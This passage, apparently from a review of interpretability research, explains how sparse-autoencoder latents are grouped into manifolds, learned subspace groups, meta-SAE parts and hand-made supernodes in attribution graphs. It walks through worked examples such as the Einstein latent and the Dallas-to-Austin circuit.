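This group does not fit neatly into any of the three regimes. If latents that ever fire together have positive couplings and the rest have negative ones, its signed cohesion is −0.6 when two neighbours are active at a time and −0.24 when three are. The group would be classed as shattering or dilution depending on the threshold, yet it describes the count well with only four more latents than the curve has dimensions.

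Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They also took a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for a different count. Making this change only in the six-dimensional subspace, at three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line.

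They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, rotate this curve against a similar one for line width. The two curves line up when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit, which signals that the end of the line is near. These heads operate on the whole curve, which is strong evidence that the ten latents belong together. The interventions used a subspace calculated from labelled character counts, so they confirm the curve directly but the grouping only indirectly, through the close match between the curve and the latents.

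Crosscoders of three sizes produced latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tiling is in some sense canonical, and that larger dictionaries do not keep dividing this curve more finely, which Michaud and colleagues had feared might happen. They did see another kind of splitting, in which three latents covered roughly the same range of counts but two of them also depended on the width of the line or the distance to its end.

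Gurnee and colleagues did not find any of this through an automatic search for groups. They had first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and failed, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. The latents gave them a starting point, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only after tests on artificial text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar hill-shaped responses in SAEs for openly available models, and reports that automatic descriptions often miss what these latents do in counting. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that can find such manifolds without supervision.

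### Learning the groups during training

Another response is to make the group the basic unit of the autoencoder. In the subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi, the encoder gives each group several numbers, which may be negative. The SAE keeps the few groups whose vectors of numbers are longest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining group adds its decoder directions to the reconstruction, weighted by its numbers. Using several directions within a group carries no penalty, which removes the pressure that leads an ordinary SAE to tile a circle with many latents. A separate penalty, the nuclear norm, shrinks the dimensions that a group hardly needs.

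Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for one feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the best solution sends practically every point to a single group if the group has enough dimensions and the penalty is small. The proof does not cover the case of several features at once, in which the encoder must also pick the right groups.

They trained such an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active per token. The table compares it with the best result on each measure from TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same total number of directions. Lower is better for absorption, and higher is better for the other measures.

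| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

To identify a family member, such as the weekday a text mentions, a classifier could use either one group of six directions or up to six ordinary latents. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the ordinary latents that best detected the family as a whole. This may have favoured latents that fire on every weekday over those that tell the days apart, so a better grouping of the same SAE's latents might close some of the gap.

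In Mistral 7B, they intervened on the groups for months and weekdays. In prompts that called for a month, removing the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The results for weekdays were similar. These tests show that a group controls whether the model names a month, but not that the group's geometry controls which month it names.

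The analyst also still has to choose the group size. Reducing it from six directions to two raised mean absorption in the concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. But larger groups can hold more than one feature. A six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so someone interested only in weekdays would still have to separate them.

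*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) develops the same principle for image models under the name block-sparse featurizers. All three versions select a block by the length of its vector of numbers. One leaves the encoder and decoder unconstrained, another uses the same perpendicular directions for both, and the third shrinks every block's vector and drops those that reach zero. Rotating the directions inside a block changes neither the vector's length nor what the block can reconstruct, so the individual directions have no meaning of their own. An analyst reads the vector's length as the feature's strength and its position inside the block as the feature's value.

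On artificial sums of known manifolds, a single block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. As Fel and colleagues describe the score, however, it uses only one SAE latent per shape. The result therefore compares one block with one latent, and doesn't test how well a group of latents assembled after training would do.

They also compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation. A large share of the bits identifies which units are active, and grouping latents into blocks reduces that share. With the sizes that Dalili and Mahdavi used, identifying 20 active groups out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, compared with about 1,089 bits for 120 active latents out of 24,576. Larger blocks leave less of the activation unexplained but require more numbers per block. For DINOv3, an image model, descriptions were shortest with blocks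 of two to four dimensions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used about three.

In Inception-v1, ordinary latents each respond to curves within a narrow range of angles, but one block stayed active for curves at every angle. Its contribution traced a closed loop as the angle changed, and 89% of the variance came from patterns that repeat one, two or three times per full turn. The pattern that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation. Fel and colleagues link this to an older observation that some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to both.

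## Can a second autoencoder break latents into shared parts?

The methods so far group whole latents, and most put each latent in only one group. But a latent for Albert Einstein could reasonably go with the latents for scientists, for Germans or for famous people. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) instead broke such latents into parts in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. They trained a second, smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Each latent became a weighted sum of the meta-SAE's units, called meta-latents, which it shares with other latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) then used the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to argue that SAEs of any size fail to find the basic units of a network.

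### Decoder directions as training data

An ordinary SAE learns from activation vectors, one for each token. A meta-SAE learns from decoder directions, one for each latent, and never receives any text. It approximates the decoder direction dᵢ of latent i as

dᵢ ≈ c + aᵢ₁m₁ + aᵢ₂m₂ + …

Here c is a constant offset, mⱼ is the direction of meta-latent j, and the strengths aᵢⱼ are never negative and mostly zero. Each meta-latent defines a group of the latents for which its strength is above zero. The strength also gives each latent's degree of membership, which a cluster does not.

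Leask and colleagues started from an SAE with 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active per latent, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

### A worked example

Suppose the parts are science (s), Germany (g) and fame (f), three perpendicular vectors of length 1. Three latents combine them as follows.

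| Latent | Decoder direction | Weight on science | Weight on Germany | Weight on fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | (s + g + f)/√3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Newton | (s + f)/√2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Goethe | (g + f)/√2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Einstein's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with both Newton's and Goethe's, which have a similarity of 0.50 with each other. If an analyst links latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, any threshold below 0.82 puts all three in one cluster, and any higher threshold leaves them separate. No threshold produces both a science group of Einstein and Newton and a Germany group of Einstein and Goethe. A meta-SAE that has learned science, Germany and fame as separate parts produces both groups, as well as a fame group containing all three.

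With only three latents, however, copying each one would be the better solution for a meta-SAE with three meta-latents, because reconstruction would be just as exact with one active meta-latent per latent instead of two or three. Shared parts become the better solution when there are many more latents than meta-latents. Ten parts, taken two or three at a time, can form 165 different latents, too many for ten meta-latents to copy one by one. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again. The parts a meta-SAE finds therefore depend partly on the size the analyst chooses.

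### What is the Einstein latent made of?

The Einstein latent in GPT-2 had six active meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The second autoencoder split a latent for rugby into parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities in general. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bussmann and colleagues describe their examples as slightly cherry-picked. A latent for democratic principles gave a vaguer result, with parts for emotional phrases and personal development. The most common meta-latent was active on 2% of all latents and had no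 clear meaning.

The parts for initial letters may result from absorption. Like the Gemma Scope latent for "short", the Einstein latent seems to include a direction for its word's first letter. The experiment on "short" is some evidence that models use at least this kind of part, although it did not involve a meta-SAE.

To score the decompositions, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent, then describe what the latents in each meta-latent's group had in common. The model then read the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and chose the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

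This is an easy test, because the four wrong candidates were random latents from a dictionary of 49,152. A description that mentions science, fame and Germany can distinguish an Einstein latent from a punctuation latent, but perhaps not from a latent for another German physicist. GPT-4o-mini had also seen the target latent's description and examples when it described the meta-latents, so its descriptions leak some information about the target. The score is evidence that the parts are broadly relevant, but it does not establish that they are complete or that the model processes them separately.

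### Is a meta-SAE just a small SAE?

The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents in smaller ones.

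In the 3,072-latent SAE, the latents most similar to the large SAE's Einstein latent cover science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, much like the meta-latents. But its nearest neighbours within the large SAE include a latent for Edison. A similarity search in a large SAE can thus return similar concepts rather than the shared attributes that a decomposition returns.

But similar parts can still group latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent, then built a second set of links between latents that were similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the similarity threshold so that both sets had the same number of links. Only about 29% of the links in each set appeared in the other. That is far above chance, since a typical latent shares a meta-latent with only about 1% of the dictionary. Still, most of the links depend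 on the method.

One possible reason, raised by a reader of the post, is that the two autoencoders learn from different samples. An ordinary SAE sees common concepts more often because they occur on more tokens. A meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, however often it fires, so it should describe rare concepts more finely than an ordinary SAE does, and common ones more coarsely.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained one meta-SAE on eight SAEs of different sizes, to see what happens when a latent splits. A latent for "talk" in a 24,576-latent SAE had a single meta-latent, for speaking. The latents it split into in the 49,152-latent SAE also had that meta-latent, and most had others as well, such as one for imperative verbs. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that this pattern is largely an effect of the meta-SAE's training data. A direction that recurs across several SAE sizes appears more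 often in that data, so it is more likely to get its own meta-latent.

### Is there a right size for an SAE?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They used the meta-SAE to test whether latents are atomic, and SAE stitching to test whether an SAE is complete.

Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the latent is novel, because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and can replace its counterparts instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They chose a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploring the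 data.

By this rule, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were new relative to a 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Some of the larger SAE's remaining latents each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAE was combining them.

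Small SAEs miss information and large ones contain compound latents, so enlarging an SAE does not lead to a complete list of atomic units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of SAE size varied by dataset. Their evidence comes from two language models and does not include very large SAEs. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

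Later work on uniqueness largely doesn't change this conclusion. *Position* (2025), which argues for making SAEs more consistent, shows that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale, under certain conditions, including that no two sparse combinations of directions produce the same vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that recovering the true concepts requires agreement between training runs. Agreement isn't enough, though, because two SAEs could learn the same compound Einstein latent.

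### Do the parts belong to the model?

Almost 45% of the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained. The gap may be larger for the Einstein latent. Its six meta-latents would account for only 37% of its squared length (the sum of the squared weights) if their directions were perpendicular and the weights optimal. Bussmann and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and that the remainder may be unique to him or may divide further.

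Still, 55% is much more than chance would produce, so the decoder directions clearly share structure. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would explain about 5% of another random direction. Training the dictionary would raise that figure, but it would stay far below 55%.

Some of that structure comes from the way the SAE was trained rather than from the language model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* applied meta-SAEs to two SAE designs, each with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations on their own. These meta-SAEs were a quarter the size of the SAEs they analysed, so the 55% is not comparable with the GPT-2 figure. The shared structure grew with SAE size in the BatchTopK design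 but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka design. This supports the view that sparsity pressure creates compound latents.

A reader of the original post objected that even an ideal SAE might have a small, lossy meta-SAE if rare properties could be dropped with little added error. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. He added that such an SAE might be neither possible nor desirable.

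A part can also have more than one interpretation. Bussmann and colleagues reason that Einstein always implies physics and Germany, so the sparsest solution is for one latent to supply all of these directions. They distinguish two philosophical accounts of concepts, one in which a concept literally contains other concepts and one in which it only supports inferences to them. A German component in the Einstein direction is compatible with both accounts, and they do not choose between them.

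Decoder directions alone also don't determine how the rest of the network uses them. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, consider the case where a fixed matrix J turns activations into outputs. The similarity of two latents' effects then equals the similarity of their firing times the cosine between Jd₁ and Jd₂, their decoder directions after multiplication by J. By the same reasoning, a part m affects the output only through Jm. If J maps the German part to zero, that part has no effect, however large its weight in the Einstein latent.

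### Moving Tokyo to France

Bussmann and colleagues ran one intervention with meta-latents, an informal case study of facts about cities in GPT-2 Small. They tried to change some facts about Tokyo to those of Paris while leaving others unchanged. First they replaced the entire Tokyo latent with the Paris latent. Then they edited the Tokyo latent's parts, removing the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and adding one for features of Romance languages.

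The table gives the log-probability of the correct answer for Tokyo minus that of the answer for Paris. A negative number means the model gives the answer for Paris a higher probability.

| Fact | Unmodified | Whole latent replaced | Parts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: Japan or France | 5.79 | −9.32 | 0.99 |
| Language: Japanese or French | 6.84 | −4.28 | −1.34 |
| Continent: Asia or Europe | 2.44 | −1.30 | 1.25 |
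| Currency: yen or euro | 3.77 | −0.89 | −1.77 |

Replacing the whole latent changed all four answers, while editing the parts changed only the language and the currency. This is evidence that meta-latents allow edits that whole latents do not. But the edit was less selective than it looks from the answers alone, because it moved the country score by 4.8, almost as much as the currency score (5.5). Japan went from more than 300 times as probable as France to less than three times, and remained the top answer mainly because it had started further ahead than the original currency had.

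Bussmann and colleagues found the edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, and only four of the 15 possible sets of changes worked. One of the four added a meta-latent for the letters "-us", which do not appear in "Paris", yet it moved Tokyo to France while leaving it in Asia. Bussmann and colleagues found the explanation for this edit unsatisfactory.

The study covered three cities and did not measure side effects on other text or compare its method with other ways of editing the same facts. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tested ordinary SAEs more strictly, comparing them with individual neurons and with directions trained for the task. The same comparison for meta-latents would show whether they have any advantage over directions found in other ways.

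### Penalising latents that are easy to rebuild

If a meta-SAE can detect compound latents, it might also help prevent them. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalty for latent i is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² at 1 and a direction of length 1, the penalty is 0.90 if the meta-SAE recovers 90% of the squared length, and 0.61 if it recovers half. The average penalty, multiplied by a weight λ₂, is added to the SAE's usual loss. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps in which the meta-SAE adapts to the new directions.

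Levinson used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents for layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. The best of nine settings, with λ₂ at 0.3 and σ² at 1, lowered the mean absolute phi between latents by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Substituting this SAE's reconstruction for the real activations increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

The reduction in phi depends heavily on the baseline. Levinson compared the new SAE with one ordinary SAE, whose mean absolute phi was 0.00227. Four other ordinary SAEs, trained to measure the variation between runs, averaged about 0.00215, with a spread of 0.00001. Against that average, the reduction is a little over 2%. With a stronger penalty (λ₂ = 1), phi rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction got even worse.

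The new SAE also scored slightly higher on a separate test of interpretability. Another language model read a description of a latent and had to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. In Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training.

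Levinson's examples also illustrate a different sense of "atomic". An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and the new SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. A latent for "cookies" similarly split into food and web tracking. The new latents are more specific than the ones they replaced, whereas a meta-SAE divides the Einstein latent into more general parts. A latent can have a single meaning and still be a sum of shared parts, as the Einstein latent is. A more direct test of the penalty would be to train a fresh meta-SAE on each finished SAE and compare how much variance the meta-SAEs explain, as the Matryoshka study did.

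## How do analysts group features into supernodes by hand?

A supernode is a group of latents that an analyst merges because they seem to have the same role in producing the next word for a single prompt. The groups described so far come instead from an autoencoder's weights or its behaviour over a large sample of text. The method comes from two Anthropic papers published together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Both papers use "feature" to mean a latent of the sparse network they trained, as does the text below.

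### A graph of one prompt

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how one latent leads to another, because the model's own neurons lie in between. A transcoder replaces those neurons, which are in the MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately. The transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and learns to produce the same output from a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

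To trace a prompt, they run the model once and record its attention patterns, which control how much information moves between tokens, and its normalisation factors. They then hold both fixed. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and these contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

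where aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t. If a feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.3 to another, the edge is +0.6. Edges can also be negative.

The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the error nodes. A feature active on two tokens has two nodes. An error node represents the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it. Error nodes keep the sums exact, but no edges lead into them and an analyst cannot interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not find the source of the refusal. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows only what information moved between tokens, not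 why it moved.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph before anyone reads it. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. The influence of one node on another along a path is the product of the shares on that path. If A is the matrix of shares, the influence along all paths is

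B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a "say Austin" feature supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and a "Texas" feature supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin". The "Texas" feature then has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on the output along this path. If it also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.40.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. The table gives their results for a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation. Completeness measures the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for.

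| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An analyst who uses the default therefore has fewer than a quarter as many nodes to group as one who keeps 95%.

### Reading and merging the features

For each remaining feature, the analyst reads the texts that activate it most strongly, along with some that activate it more weakly. The interface also lists the next tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, and the nodes with the strongest edges to and from it. Features in early layers often respond to a specific word. Features in late layers often promote a specific next word and are labeled "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to interpret.

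Analysts use these clues to separate "Texas" features from "say Austin" features. They label a feature "Texas" if it fires on passages about Texas, and "say Austin" if its main effect is to make "Austin" more likely as the next word. Clustering features by topic might merge the two groups. The "Texas" features feed into the "say Austin" features, so merging them would hide the step that the analyst wants to examine.

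Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode.

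Ameisen and colleagues made a much looser supernode for a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. It combines features for "Michael", for his full name and for other celebrities with some features that also respond to unrelated things. One of these fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan, but they included it because it had a relevant role on this prompt.

Analysts generally want the features in a supernode to promote other members and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Within any pair, only the feature in the earlier layer can promote the other, because edges run from earlier layers to later ones. Two features in the same layer have no edge between them. Analysts also tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction or by the graph's edges, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed.

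Interpreting a feature from its examples is also error-prone. When Claude does addition, some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook one of these for a feature that responds to any sum ending in 5. They found the error by testing the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list exists for features related to refusing requests, and the researchers expect their labels there to be less precise.

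### What an arrow between supernodes can hide

Once the supernodes are in place, the many edges between their members become a single arrow. Its weight from supernode S to supernode T is

W(S→T) = Σₜ eₜ (Σₛ A′ₜₛ) / Σₜ eₜ

Here A′ₜₛ is the edge weight from member s to member t. Judging by its name, the factor eₜ, which Ameisen and colleagues call frac_external, is probably the share of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula sums the edge weights from S to each member of T, then averages these sums over T's members, giving less weight to members that receive more of their input from within T. Suppose T has two members, one that receives 0.4 from S and has an external share of 1, and another that receives 0.1 and has an external share of 0.5. The arrow's weight is then (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5, or 0.30.

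Because the formula adds the members' edges, opposite effects can cancel. If one member of S sends +0.4 to a target and another sends −0.3, the diagram shows one weak arrow of +0.1. The arrow would be the same if each member sent +0.05. Turning off one member at a time distinguishes these cases. In the first, the target's input falls by 0.4 without the positive member and rises by 0.3 without the negative one. In the second, it falls by 0.05 without either one. Turning off the whole supernode does not distinguish them, because the input falls by 0.1 in both cases.

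Pruning uses absolute values, so it would tend to keep both strong edges. They cancel only when the analyst merges the features, and someone who then omits weak arrows from the diagram would lose two of the target's strongest inputs. Preferring members whose effects have the same sign helps prevent this, but two features can have same-sign effects on most later nodes and opposite effects on one.

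Merging features can also hide the order in which they activate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer and found Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other in turn through the later layers. If an analyst merges all the Copenhagen features into one supernode and all the Denmark features into another, the two supernodes form a loop, which cannot exist in the original graph. A cross-layer transcoder can do part of the merging before an analyst opens the graph. Here it reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to features in layer 1, so the exchange didn't appear in its graph.

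### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state where Dallas lies. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues it with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Analysts merged the features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so the route through "Texas" and the shortcut can both contribute to the answer.

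An attribution graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the diagram in Claude itself by suppressing one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

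They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" supernode in the corresponding position. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because damage to almost any important part of the computation can stop a model from saying "Austin", while few changes would make it name the capital of California. They also tried replacements that were not US states, and some of these had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed.

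### Building supernodes with public tools

Claude's weights are not public, but other researchers can apply the method to open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a software library that computes attribution graphs, prunes them and displays them in an interactive interface. The user clicks on a node to see its strongest edges and the texts on which it fires, and can pin useful nodes to a separate pane, merge them into supernodes and label them. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes and the groups, so another person can open the same annotated graph or extract the supernodes for an experiment. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents and similar features, offers the same functions without programming and adds descriptions written by a language model.

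Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Their chart gives the prompt as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10, over layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from several organisations, reports that Gemma's graph also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

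Neuronpedia later let users steer supernodes directly from the graph. Lin (2025) demonstrated this on the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature that was not in the graph produced "Sacramento". Lin calls such results strong evidence for the proposed steps but not proof.

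### A role on one prompt is not a shape

The annotated Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published has a Texas supernode with six features, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. All six are active on the token "Dallas". They are grouped because, on this prompt, they all seem to carry the information that the state is Texas. The procedure does not require their decoder directions to be similar or to span a small subspace.

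This claim differs from the one Engels and colleagues made about the days of the week. To show that a feature is multidimensional, researchers need its values on many inputs, which form a cloud of points whose shape they can test. On one prompt and one token, each member of a supernode has a single strength, so the group's contribution to any layer is a single point, which isn't enough to reveal a circle. Features that cover opposite sides of a circle could not even appear together on one token, because the graph includes only active features.

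Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of inputs rather than a helix. The review compares such a graph to a record of one run of a program, because the graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

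A supernode's member features can also change from prompt to prompt while its label stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The "say during" features also became less general as the transcoder grew. An analyst could draw a "say during" supernode in all twelve graphs, but no feature would belong to every one. This makes it hard to test whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on others.

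Even within one graph, a feature's role can depend on its position, so two nodes for the same feature may not belong in the same supernode. In the Dallas graph, the layer 20 feature in the Texas supernode is active again on the final word, "is". Hanna and colleagues pinned that second node but left it outside the supernode. In their graph for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, a layer 21 feature is active on both "Jordan" and the final word, and they put both nodes in the "basketball" supernode. Either choice may be reasonable, since a feature on the final word can influence the answer more directly than the same feature earlier in the sentence.

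### Does a successful intervention confirm the boundary?

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit its result. The experiments support the claim that these groups can steer the model's answer, but they provide much weaker evidence about which features belong in each group.

Suppose the six members of a Texas supernode contribute 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, 0.82 in total. Multiplying their strengths by −4 changes that input by −5 × 0.82, or −4.1. An analyst who had included only the two strongest members could get the same change by multiplying their strengths by −7.2. The analyst could also add a seventh feature that has no effect on the answer without changing the result. A successful intervention therefore shows that the group contains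 enough of the right features for the chosen multiplier, but not that the group is complete or that every member belongs.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven", and they often need to do more than turn a feature off to change the output. In the acronym example, the supernode for saying a word with A as its second letter had one member, while the one for D as the first letter had six. Reversing the sign of the single feature had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 did affect it. The researchers also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

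Some of the expected effects are guaranteed. In the kind of intervention both papers use, the analyst calculates the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, holds them fixed, and lets the later layers run normally. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph, because the intervention reproduces the same sums. So if suppressing "Dallas" weakens a Texas feature inside the range, that doesn't independently confirm the graph. Effects in later layers, and especially changes in the model's answer, can contradict the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the answer as the most important test.

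In a broader test of single features, Ameisen and colleagues turned off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. This supports using the graph to decide which features matter, but it does not show where one group ends and the next begins.

To test a group's boundary, an analyst would have to vary its membership while keeping the strength fixed. Removing one member at a time would identify members that contribute nothing and reveal opposing effects that partly cancel, like +0.4 and −0.3. Adding the most similar feature outside the group would show whether the boundary excludes something relevant, and testing random groups of the same size would show how easily the answer changes.

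### Labour and subjectivity

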